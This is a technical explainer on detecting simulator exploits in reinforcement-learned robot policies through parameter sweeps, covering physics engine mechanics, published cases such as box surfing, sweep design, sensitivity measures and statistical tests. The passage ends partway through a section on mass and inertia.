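# Testing robot policies for simulator exploits by changing physical parameters

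## Simulated physics, learned policies and simulator exploits

A physics simulator is a program that predicts how robots and objects move. Engineers use simulators to train robot control software without risking damage to real robots, and to compare controllers under repeatable conditions. This training produces a policy, which is a learned rule that turns a robot's observations (such as camera images and joint angles) into actions such as motor torques.

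Simulated physics is always an approximation, and a policy can score well in a simulator because it has come to depend on a mistake in that approximation. Evaluators can check for this with fairly little effort. They freeze the policy so that it stops learning, run it at a series of values for one physical parameter, such as the weight of an object or the slipperiness of the floor, and record how its performance changes. This procedure is called a parameter sweep. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of what the simulator computes and what the training rewarded.

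### What happens in one time step

Simulated time advances in small steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a step lasts 2 or 4 milliseconds and a single action from the policy spans tens of steps. At each step, a rigid-body engine computes forward dynamics, detects collisions and solves constraints, according to *Theory and Modeling*, the documentation for one such engine, Genesis World.

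When a simulated robot arm pushes a drawer shut, forward dynamics gives the accelerations of the arm and drawer under the motor torques, gravity and joint resistance. Collision detection finds where shapes touch or overlap, in this case the fingertip and the drawer front. The constraint solver then searches for contact forces that keep the fingertip from passing through the drawer front and stop the drawer at the end of its rail.

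The equation of motion in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter from the manual of an engine that many robotics researchers use, comes down to this:

M·a + c = τ + f

Here a is the acceleration of the joints and M is their inertia. The term c collects gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself, τ the forces from motors, springs and dampers, and f the forces from contacts and other constraints. Finding f is the hard part. Once the engine has it, it solves for a and moves everything forward by the time step h. In a common scheme it updates the velocity v before the position q:

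v(t + h) = v(t) + h·a(t)

q(t + h) = q(t) + h·v(t + h)

Physics engines simplify contact most. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction varies with speed. MuJoCo treats contact as soft, letting bodies overlap slightly and removing the overlap over several steps. PhysX, an engine from the chip company NVIDIA, pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed. In one episode traced by Zhou and colleagues, a policy had placed a can correctly inside a basket when PhysX falsely detected an overlap with the basket's thin wall. Within one step the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, the can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. An error of this kind can just as well lead a benchmark to record a success for a bad policy.

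### Physical parameters and numerical settings

The values an engineer can change in a simulator form a list, or vector, written ξ (xi). Some entries are physical parameters, which represent properties of the world. Six of these parameters matter most for sweeps.

- Mass, in kilograms, determines how much force it takes to accelerate a body and how hard gravity pulls on it.
- The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force that a contact can resist before it slips, divided by the force that presses the surfaces together. It has no unit. At a coefficient of 0.5, a box that weighs 10 newtons starts to slide under a push of 5 newtons.
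- Joint damping is a resistance that grows with the speed of a joint. Its unit is the newton-second per metre for a sliding joint, such as a drawer, and the newton-metre-second per radian for a hinge. In the robot description format that ROS's *Adding physical and collision properties*, a tutorial for a widely used robotics toolkit, explains, damping and joint friction both default to zero. A drawer whose modeller forgot them glides without loss.
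- Latency is the delay between a measurement and the moment when the action based on it takes effect, usually in milliseconds. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second covers 4 centimetres during a latency of 40 milliseconds.
- Contact stiffness is the force with which the engine pushes two bodies apart for each unit of overlap, in newtons per metre. NVIDIA describes it as a spring constant in the settings of its Isaac Sim simulator for the Newton engine, with a default of 10,000. If that figure is in newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram object resting on one contact sinks in by about a millimetre.
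- Contact damping resists the speed at which touching bodies press together or separate, in newton-seconds per metre. With too little of it, objects bounce.

The remaining entries of ξ are numerical settings with no counterpart in the real world, such as the time step and the number of iterations the constraint solver runs. MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. Too large a step makes the simulation unstable, and too small a step wastes computing time. Since a real drawer has no time step, a policy that has truly learned to close drawers should not depend on the simulator's time step. The nominal setting, ξ₀, consists of the default values of all entries of ξ, which are usually the values the policy was trained under.

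### How training raises the return

Most of the policies in question come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate it with a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The total reward that a policy collects in one run of the task, or episode, is its return. Its average over many episodes depends on the policy π and on the simulator:

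J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

E is the average, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. When a robot either passes or fails a task, evaluators use the success rate instead.

Training starts with a policy that acts roughly at random. The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, makes those actions more likely, and repeats. It aims to maximize J(π, ξ₀), which doesn't depend on how the policy performs in the real world. Unless the engineers vary ξ during training, a technique called domain randomization, the policy trains only at the nominal setting. Training often runs for millions of episodes, so even if an error in the simulated physics only rarely increases the reward, the algorithm has a fair chance of finding it and then reinforcing the actions that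 triggered it.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case of simulator exploitation. Its simulators were neural networks trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes run outside the learned model. A hand-written physics engine is harder to exploit than a network trained without any falls, but training still favors policies that exploit the engine's errors.

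### Exploits, brittleness and the reality gap

Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the world the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which belongs to one particular policy:

performance gap = | J in simulation − J in the real world |

Part of the reality gap comes from wrong values in ξ. Friction and inertia are hard to measure, and they change as a robot wears. Another part comes from effects that the simulator leaves out, such as links that bend under load or a battery whose voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, and no choice of ξ can add them. A robust policy can still work both in simulation and on the real robot despite the gap.

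When a policy fails on the real robot, the cause may be a simulator exploit or ordinary brittleness. A simulator exploit is a behavior whose success depends on simulated physics that the real world does not have. For example, a walking robot's foot might sink slightly into the simulated floor at each stride, causing the solver to propel the leg forward, which no real floor would do. Ordinary brittleness is the failure of a physically valid behavior under small changes from the nominal setting. A walker trained at a friction coefficient of 0.8 may take long strides that slip at 0.6, but the same gait would probably work on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8.

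Both walkers earn a high return at ξ₀, and both may fall over in the laboratory. The difference between a brittle policy and an exploit matters to anyone deciding whether a robot may work near people, such as a hospital that wants a delivery robot in a corridor full of patients. If the policy is brittle, the robot has a real skill with narrow limits. Engineers can measure the floor, cap the load, and keep the robot in conditions where the simulated success rate still applies. If the policy is an exploit, the skill behind that success rate may not exist, there are no limits to stay within, and nobody has seen what the robot will do without the false physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform very well in simulation simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies, and that transferring them can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Mistaking brittleness for an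 exploit is less serious, but a team that does so may throw away a usable policy or spend months repairing a simulator that was accurate enough.

### Surfing boxes and rebounding drawers

The best-known exploit comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play the game in MuJoCo. The agents were spheres that could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. Seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each episode. The agents earned no reward for touching the boxes and ramps around them.

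After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage. By 380 million episodes, though, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, gripping it, and riding it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built anything.

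Surfing works because the designers wrote the movement action to apply a force to the agent whether or not it is on the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate cannot glide across a room this way, because they have to push against something other than the crate. Surfing therefore fits the definition of an exploit, even though the solver made no error.

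Dharna and colleagues, in their collection of surprising AI behavior, describe surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. The 2019 paper's explanation, the movement rule, is narrower and more useful to a tester. The collection also includes a trick from the same game that did depend on bad contact physics. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The two tricks should respond to different changes. Contact stiffness and the time step affect how far a ramp can sink into a wall, so changing them could well end the ramp trick. Heavier boxes would slow a surfer down, but no value of mass or friction would restore the missing push against the ground. These are predictions from the mechanisms, and neither account includes a sweep that tests them. The game was not unusual in having exploits. In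 *Emergent tool use*, a blog post on the project, OpenAI's team wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

The other case, which involves a robot arm, is less clear-cut. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, Pham (2026) compared four versions of each of nine household objects with moving parts. The versions differed in physical values such as mass and joint damping. Human annotators prepared the first version, and simulator defaults supplied the joint stiffness and damping they had not specified. The second used estimates from a single query to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, and the third used a weighted average of estimates from 25 queries. The fourth came from Pham's method, which corrects such estimates with feedback from the simulator. Pham trained a fresh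 policy by reinforcement learning for every version of every object, with 4,096 simulated copies of the task running in parallel.

Averaged over the nine tasks, success rates were 97.5% for Pham's version, 45.7% for the 25-query version and 11.1% for each of the other two. On the task of closing a cabinet drawer, however, all four versions reached 100%, even though three of the four drawers were faulty. In trials where a different, pretrained policy pushed the same drawers, the annotators' drawer resisted motion and would not close fully, the two with unrefined model estimates closed and then oscillated, and only the fourth slid shut and stayed there. Pham reports that the policies trained by reinforcement learning made up for the faulty drawers by applying force repeatedly, and concludes that such policies can exploit simulator artifacts to reach task success.

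The reward probably contributed to the pushing. It gave credit for a nearly closed drawer only while the gripper was close by, so letting go gained a policy nothing. It is doubtful that the pushing is an exploit in the strict sense, since a robot that keeps pushing would probably close a real drawer too. But the false physics did shape the motion, and a robot that keeps pushing after the drawer has closed could injure someone's fingers. The pushing also made the score uninformative, because a score of 100% could not distinguish a sound drawer from three faulty ones. Watching the policies had not settled the matter either. Pham had inspected their behavior by hand across the tasks and judged it physically interpretable.

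A parameter sweep would test the drawer policies more directly. An evaluator could raise the joint damping until the rebound disappeared and see whether the frozen policy still closed the drawer. The hypothesis behind such tests is that when success depends on a physics error, performance should vary with the error and collapse when a change removes it, even if the task is no harder. Changing only the time step may be enough. The same should hold for a simulated navigation robot that reaches its goal by sliding along the walls it hits. Performance that rests on sound physics should instead vary with the difficulty of the task, dropping as the load gets heavier or the floor more slippery. Real performance curves are rarely this clear, and few published sweeps were run to look for exploits.

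## How a parameter sweep is run and scored

For the walker trained at a friction coefficient of 0.8, an evaluator might choose test values of 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. Most of the work is keeping everything except friction fixed and not mistaking noise for an effect of friction.

### Freezing the policy and fixing the seeds

A frozen policy keeps the neural network weights it had at the end of training. Many policies also rescale their observations with running averages, and the evaluator has to freeze those too, or the policy will slowly adjust to the new physics during the test. Some policies can use memory to adapt within a single episode. This ability is part of the policy, so the evaluator leaves it on and clears the memory before each new episode.

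A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In a robot simulator, it typically determines the starting positions, the sensor noise and any random pushes. If the evaluator uses the same list of seeds at every setting, the walker gets the same starting positions and pushes at a friction of 0.6 as at 0.8. *APEX* (2026), a study of precise robot manipulation, sweeps joint friction over seven values while holding the seeds, the controller gains and the reference motion constant.

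The policy may also add randomness. One policy that Zhou and colleagues tested samples its actions without a fixed seed, so every rerun is a new episode even from an identical start. An evaluator can seed the action sampling as well, or make the policy always take its most likely action. Separating the episodes used to set up a test from those that are scored also helps. *RoboAda* (2026), which runs frozen manipulation policies under changed payloads, latencies and motor strengths, uses separate starting states for development and for the final runs, and fixed its settings before the final runs began.

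### Choosing parameters, ranges and grids

An evaluator who already suspects a mechanism uses that suspicion to choose which parameters to sweep. If a walker's feet seem to sink into the floor, for example, the evaluator varies contact stiffness and the time step before mass. Without a suspicion, the evaluator has to sweep all the parameters that affect the task.

Each physical parameter needs a plausible range, meaning the values that the real robot and its surroundings could have, given measurement error and wear. The width of the range depends on how well anyone can measure the quantity. In *DrEureka*, a method that uses a language model to set up robot training, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured a mass of 46 grams for the cube that their robot hand had to rotate, so a range of a few grams either way would do. Floor friction that nobody has measured needs a much wider range.

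Values outside the plausible range are worth testing too, for three reasons. First, some of them make the task impossible, so a policy that succeeds anyway must be relying on something other than sound physics. For example, no robot can walk across a level floor without friction. Sargent's tutorial on validating simulation models describes a similar check on models themselves, the degenerate test, which uses input values that should make the model's behavior break down. *RoboAda* includes objects that look unchanged but are 100 times heavier. Second, extreme values show whether a setting has any effect. Ma and colleagues found that a few of the properties in their simulator had none, and dropped them. Third, an exploit may work across the whole plausible range, giving it the same flat profile there as a robust policy, and only a more extreme value reveals the difference. Failures outside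 the plausible range should not count against the policy, however, since the real robot will never meet those conditions.

The evaluator then picks the grid of values. A linear grid has equal steps, and a logarithmic grid has equal ratios. For nine values from ξ_min to ξ_max, the logarithmic grid is

ξₖ = ξ_min · (ξ_max / ξ_min)^(k/8), for k = 0, 1, …, 8

Logarithmic grids suit quantities that vary by large factors, such as stiffness, and quantities whose effect is strongest at the low end. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a testing tool from the company AgentAI, samples friction this way between 0.05 and 1.2. Nine equal steps over that range would place two values below 0.3, where objects start to slip, and nine equal ratios place five there. Linear grids suit latencies and offsets, which can be zero. A test of a drone controller in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial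 Robots* (2026) mixes the two approaches, with errors in mass proportional to the nominal mass and errors in motor time constants in plain seconds. (It alters the description of the drone that the policy receives, which is a different test from altering the drone.)

The grid should contain the nominal value and several values close to it. If a policy works only within 5% of the nominal friction and the grid has steps of 25%, the profile will show one high point between two low ones, and nobody can tell how narrow the peak is.

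### Running the episodes and recording behavior

At each setting, the evaluator runs the same number of episodes and records the return or the success rate. A success rate alone can hide a large change in performance. *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Omnidirectional 3D Jumping in Quadruped Robots* (2025) reports 100 simulated jumps for each combination of robot, jump and parameter change, and measures how far from the target the robot lands. In one set of 40-centimetre jumps, changing the joint damping raised the error from 1.5 to 5.9 centimetres. If the study had counted only landings within 10 centimetres of the target, the success rate might have been the same at both settings.

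Behavior is even more informative when the evaluator suspects an exploit. For a walker, the evaluator can log the gait (the order in which the feet touch down and the share of time each spends on the ground), the timing and force of contacts, and the body's path. For an arm, the most important things to log are the gripper's path and when it touches and releases the object. In Pham's drawer task, where all policies scored 100%, a log of contact forces would have shown the repeated pushing.

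Such logs also help explain failures. With a payload of 35 newtons, a frozen policy in *RoboAda* follows the right route but runs out of time, which points to a lack of strength rather than a bad plan. Kim swept friction for a hand-written pick-and-place controller and found that the type of failure changed. At low friction the gripper kept slipping until time ran out, and at high friction most failures were collisions. A success-rate curve would have shown only that performance improved as friction increased.

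The sensitivity profile is a plot of performance against the parameter, with an error bar at each value, a mark at the nominal setting and shading over the plausible range. Plotting the behavior measures below it on the same parameter axis makes it easy to see, for example, that the gait changes at the same friction where the success rate drops. For two parameters, the profile is a map. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains two such maps, which show the average reward of two walking policies across contact stiffness and damping.

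### Measures of a sensitivity profile

A few numbers can summarize a profile. In an invented example, the walker succeeds in 5% of episodes at a friction coefficient of 0.4, 45% at 0.6, 90% at 0.8, 88% at 1.0 and 81% at 1.2, and the plausible range of coefficients is 0.6 to 1.0.

| Measure | Formula | Walker | If returns can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | R(ξ) = J(π, ξ) / J(π, ξ₀) | 0.50 at friction 0.6 | Fails |
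| Tolerance band width | b − a, where a to b is the unbroken stretch around ξ₀ with R ≥ 0.8 | At least 0.48 (from 0.72 to 1.2) | Fails |
| Local slope | [J(π, ξ₀ + δ) − J(π, ξ₀ − δ)] / 2δ | About 1.1 per unit of friction, for δ = 0.2 | Works |
| Asymmetry | [(b − ξ₀) − (ξ₀ − a)] / (b − a) | 0.67 | Fails |
| Worst case | Minimum of J(π, ξ) over a set of settings Ξ | 45% over the plausible range | Works |

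The lower edge of the band, 0.72, comes from drawing a straight line between the measured points. The upper edge is unknown because the walker retains 90% of its performance where the grid ends.

Retention makes sense only if zero means no performance. A success rate meets that condition, but many rewards include penalties for energy use or falls, so the return can drop below zero. If the return falls from −50 to −100, retention is 2, as if the policy had become twice as good. If the nominal return is close to zero, the ratio can become very large. Retention can mislead even when returns are positive, because adding a constant to the reward changes it. A drop from 100 to 50 gives a retention of 0.5, but with an extra reward of 1 for each of the 1,000 steps in an episode, the same two runs would have earned 1,100 and 1,050, and retention would be 0.95. The tolerance band and the asymmetry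 have the same problems because they are calculated from retention.

Working with differences avoids this. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a robustness benchmark, use the score

(v − v_TD3) / | v_M2TD3 − v_TD3 |

where v is the return of the policy under test, v_TD3 the return of a policy trained only at the nominal setting, and v_M2TD3 that of a policy trained against worst-case physics. A constant added to every return cancels out. For a single policy, an evaluator can do the same by subtracting the return of a robot that does nothing from both parts of the retention formula, provided that the policy does better than that robot at the nominal setting.

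The local slope can miss an exploit because drops on either side of the nominal value can cancel. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time at the nominal friction and 10% of the time on either side, the slope is zero. Reporting the change in each direction separately reveals both drops. The worst case ignores the shape of the profile and depends entirely on the chosen set of parameter values. It can still be useful for predicting real performance. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) ranks walking policies for a humanoid robot by an estimate of their worst-case performance and compares the ranking with results on the real robot.

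### One parameter at a time, or several at once

In a one-at-a-time sweep, the evaluator changes one parameter at a time and leaves the others at their nominal values. With five parameters, nine values each and 100 episodes per value, this takes 5 × 9 × 100 = 4,500 episodes. Running the nominal setting once instead of five times saves 400 of them. A full grid over the same values has 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations and takes about 5.9 million episodes. Kim ran 20,000 episodes in about nine hours on one graphics card. At that speed, the one-at-a-time sweep would take about two hours and the full grid almost four months.

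A sweep that changes one parameter at a time misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on another. For example, suppose a gripper squeezes a 0.5-kilogram object between two fingers with a force of 10 newtons each, at a friction coefficient of 0.5. Friction can hold up to 10 newtons, and the object weighs about 5. If the evaluator halves the friction or doubles the mass, the gripper still just barely holds the object, so it would pass a separate sweep of each parameter. If the evaluator does both, friction can hold only 5 newtons, the object weighs about 10, and it falls. In Kim's data, the interaction between friction and mass was the strongest of those tested, and heavier objects needed more friction to reach a success rate of 50%.

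*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* makes the same criticism with a geometric argument. If every parameter runs from −1 to 1 with the nominal value at 0, the possible combinations fill a cube. All points of a one-at-a-time sweep lie inside the ball that just touches the cube's sides. With two parameters, the ball fills 79% of the cube, with five it fills 16%, and with ten it fills 0.25%. Saltelli (2016) therefore concludes that a one-at-a-time sweep of ten parameters leaves 99.75% of the cube unexplored, and recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over all combinations.

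Latin hypercube sampling is one way to spread out the settings. To draw n settings, the evaluator cuts the range of each parameter into n equal slices and uses every slice exactly once, in random combinations. Kim drew 10,000 settings this way over eight parameters for one robot arm. Then, for each parameter, Kim looked for values at which the success rate was between 30% and 70%, and drew another 10,000 settings from these values, near the border between success and failure. A statistical model fitted to the first batch ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 75.4% of the time, and the second batch raised this only to 78.0%. The second batch may also miss exploits, because they can lie well inside the region of success, away from the border.

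Other methods measure interactions directly. The Morris method starts from random settings and changes each parameter once in turn. If the same change has a very different effect from different starting points, the parameter interacts with others or has a curved effect. With 20 starting points and five parameters, this takes 20 × 6 = 120 settings, or 12,000 episodes at 100 per setting. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the Morris method as a common first step before a more expensive analysis.

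One such analysis uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the results. A parameter's main effect is the share of the variance it explains alone, and its total effect also includes all its interactions with other parameters. As *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains, a total effect larger than the main effect shows that the parameter interacts with others, but not which ones. A typical design with 1,000 base samples needs 7,000 settings for five parameters. To save simulation time, evaluators can fit a fast statistical model to fewer runs and compute the indices from the model.

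Search methods can be used to find settings where the policy fails. Bayesian optimization, for instance, uses the results so far to choose the next setting where the policy is likely to do badly. This finds bad settings quickly but doesn't show how the policy performs across the remaining settings. An evaluator looking for exploits could also search for settings where the policy succeeds even though the task should be impossible.

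### How many episodes are enough

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way of stating its uncertainty. For a measured rate p in n episodes, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. With 18 successes in 20 episodes the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 in 100 it runs from about 83% to 94%. Ten successes in ten sound conclusive, but a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an interval of 72% to 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks.

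Even 100 episodes per setting are too few to detect small changes in a profile. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials in each group. The large drops that matter most for exploits take far fewer episodes to detect. The interval is 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten and 2% to 40% for one in ten. These intervals don't overlap, so ten episodes per setting are enough to find a collapse. It makes sense to start with a few episodes at many settings and run the rest where the profile changes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, recommends sequential tests, which can stop once there is enough evidence, but warns against reporting their results with an interval designed for a fixed number of trials.

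None of these intervals accounts for errors in the simulator. Running more episodes makes the estimate of the simulated success rate more precise, but that rate may still differ from the real robot's. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate this difference by repeating some simulated trials on real hardware in matching conditions. Real trials are expensive, and they note that most studies run only 20 to 40.

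Using the same seeds at every setting makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult start lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. If the scores at two settings have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of their average difference over n seeds is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

At a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as running ten times as many unpaired episodes. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, but in an economic simulation. Robots in contact with objects are less predictable, since a tiny change can determine whether a grasp slips. *DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams, predicts a benefit when the change is small and the robots' paths remain similar, so pairing should help most near the nominal setting. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison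 less precise.

The usual paired test for pass/fail outcomes is McNemar's, which uses only the seeds whose outcome changed. Suppose the walker succeeds on 90 of 100 seeds at the nominal setting and on 82 at a changed one. A test that treats these as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.10. If ten seeds went from success to failure and two went the other way, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04, which is stronger evidence that the change affected the success rate.

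Sweeps also involve many comparisons. The five-parameter sweep has 40 settings besides the nominal one, so at the usual 5% threshold an evaluator should expect two false alarms even if none of the changes has any effect. Chance also lowers the worst-case result. If the true success rate is 90% at every setting, the lowest of the 40 measured rates will still be around 83%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00125. A better safeguard is to rerun the suspicious settings on fresh seeds. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does both, accepting a policy only if it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference on new scenarios, after allowing for all comparisons.

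### A published sweep: the Reward Aware Physics Prior

DrEureka contains a one-at-a-time sweep that is simple enough to state in full. Ma and colleagues wanted GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to choose the ranges for domain randomization, and needed to give it sensible limits. They call the procedure for finding these limits the Reward Aware Physics Prior:

1. Take a policy trained at the simulator's default settings.
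2. For each parameter, list the values to try, and set the lower limit to infinity and the upper limit to minus infinity.
3. Set the parameter to one of these values, leave all others at their defaults, and run the policy.
4. If the run meets the success criterion, lower the lower limit to this value if it is smaller, and raise the upper limit to it if it is larger.
5. After the last value, return the two limits.

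For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, the score at each time step was exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed. The score is 1 at the target speed and 0.37 at 1.5 metres per second. The sweep narrowed some parameter ranges and left others unchanged, and GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges for training.

| Parameter | Values searched | Limits found | Example of GPT-4's choice |
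|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (multiple of default) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The limits were useful for training. Policies trained on GPT-4's choices ran at an average of 1.66 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 1.43 for policies trained on the full limits. When GPT-4 was given only the wide search ranges, the average was 0.08, and 15 of 16 policies moved so violently that the researchers counted their runs as zero.

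The procedure is much weaker as a test for exploits. The friction limits include zero, so the policy apparently passed at a value where running should be impossible. This may be harmless, because some engines average the friction coefficients of the two touching surfaces, so a foot with zero friction can still grip a rough floor. Policies trained with the same reward and without randomization also ran on the real robot, at 1.21 metres per second compared with 1.70 in simulation, so their gait cannot have depended entirely on false physics. An evaluator would still want to inspect the zero-friction run, but the procedure simply counts it as a success.

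The procedure also keeps only the lowest and highest passing values. Suppose a policy passes at friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 and fails at 0.6 and 0.8. The procedure returns 0.2 to 1.0, which includes both failures. A gap like this could be noise, especially with a single run per value, or it could mean that the policy succeeds in two different ways, one of which might be an exploit. With a nominal value of 0.4, the tolerance band as defined above would end before 0.6, leaving the pass at 1.0 outside the band as a result to investigate. Keeping the whole list of passes and failures would require no extra simulation, because the sweep has already run those episodes.

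## Changing mass, friction and joint damping

DrEureka's passing run at zero friction stands out only because running without friction is physically impossible. An evaluator needs to predict how changing each parameter should affect performance before looking at a sensitivity profile, because almost any curve is easy to explain afterwards. These predictions come from the equation of motion, M·a + c = τ + f, in which mass, friction and damping have different roles.

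### What sound physics predicts

Mass affects both the inertia M and, through gravity, c. As the robot gets heavier, performance should fall slowly at first, because a policy that reacts to its sensors can make up for much of the extra load while the motors have strength to spare. Performance should fall steeply once the motors reach their limits.

A drone shows where such a limit lies. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* trains its six-rotor policy only on drones that can push upward with more than 2.5 times their own weight. If a drone's greatest thrust F is exactly 2.5 times its weight, its greatest upward acceleration is

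a = F/m − g = 1.5·g ≈ 14.7 m/s²

With twice the mass and the same rotors, the drone's maximum upward acceleration drops to about 2.5 m/s². Above 2.5 times the original mass, the drone cannot stay in the air, so a policy that still hovers must be getting lift from an error in the simulator.

Performance may also fall when a robot gets lighter, because a frozen policy that pushes as hard as before will overshoot. A collapse after a mass change of one or two percent is more suspicious, especially if the motors were working well below their limits. But a delicate, valid gait could fail the same way, so the collapse doesn't prove an exploit. A change in mass can also alter the size of the contact solver's errors.

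Friction enters through the contact forces f, where it caps the sideways force at μ·N, with μ the friction coefficient and N the force pressing the surfaces together. A walker should slip and fall when μ is lower than its gait needs. Above that value the extra grip goes unused, so the profile should level off, although a robot that drags its feet may start to stumble. A robot that pushes a box across the floor should do worse as friction increases, because friction under the box resists the push. For a walker, the warning signs are performance that holds up as friction approaches zero, and success only in a narrow range of friction, with failures above and below it.

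Joint damping adds a torque of −d·ω, where ω is the speed of the joint and d the damping coefficient. Under a constant motor torque τ, and with nothing else acting on it, a joint speeds up until the two torques cancel, at

ω = τ/d

Doubling a joint's damping halves the top speed its motor can sustain. A running robot should therefore slow down steadily as damping increases, while a slow-moving arm should hardly be affected. With very little damping, joints overshoot and oscillate. A joint that turns faster than its motor's maximum torque allows is suspicious, unless gravity or another part of the robot is helping to turn it. Success that requires almost no damping is also worth checking, because every real joint loses some energy.

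### The friction limit

Friction sets a limit that an evaluator can check without a second policy or a real robot. Suppose a robot moves over flat ground and friction is the only horizontal force on it. If the robot isn't accelerating up or down, the ground supports exactly its weight, so N = m·g. The horizontal force is then at most μ·m·g, and dividing by the mass gives

a ≤ μ·g

At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the acceleration limit is about 4.9 m/s², whatever the robot weighs. In the first second, a robot starting from rest can reach at most 4.9 m/s and travel at most 2.5 m.

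A policy that exceeds the limit is using faulty physics, even if a wide tolerance band makes it look robust. For example, a walker might succeed at every friction coefficient from 0.1 to 2, yet reach 2 metres per second within one second at a coefficient of 0.1. Friction would account for only 0.98 metres per second of that speed.

Robots that hop or run need a more careful check. During push-off, the ground pushes up with more than the robot's weight, so the horizontal acceleration can briefly exceed μ·g. In flight, there is no contact force. Over any period that starts and ends with the same vertical velocity, the average upward force equals the robot's weight, so the average horizontal acceleration still cannot exceed μ·g. The evaluator should therefore average over whole strides and use the robot's centre of mass instead of its torso or a foot.

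The formula has to use the friction coefficient that the engine applies at the contact. By default, MuJoCo uses the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients, so lowering only the floor's friction may change nothing. The limit doesn't apply if the robot can push against a wall or roll down a slope.

The evaluator has to log the robot's speed to detect an impossibly fast launch, because the launch barely changes the return. In HalfCheetah, a standard MuJoCo task, a two-legged robot runs in a vertical plane. Its reward at each step is roughly its forward speed in metres per second, and an episode has 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. A return of 6,300 therefore means an average speed of about 6.3 metres per second. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, the robot needs at least 1.6 seconds to reach that speed. If a physics error launched it at full speed instantly, the return would rise by only about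 100 points, less than 2%.

### One mass, every mass, or inertia as well

"Doubling the mass" can mean several different tests. Simulators store a body's mass separately from its rotational inertia, which measures how hard the body is to turn. Making a limb from a material twice as dense would double both. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021 workshop paper) describes multiplying all of MuJoCo's body masses by one number and mentions no change to the inertias.

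How much it matters that a link's mass is changed without its inertia depends on the movement. A uniform rod of mass m and length L that swings about one end has an inertia of m·L²/3. A quarter of this is the rod's inertia about its own centre, and the rest comes from the centre moving around the joint. If an evaluator doubles only the mass value, the inertia about the centre stays the same and the rest doubles, so the total grows by a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.

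The difference is larger for a body in free flight. The multirotor study's equations are

dv/dt = F/m + g and dω/dt = J⁻¹·(T − ω × J·ω)

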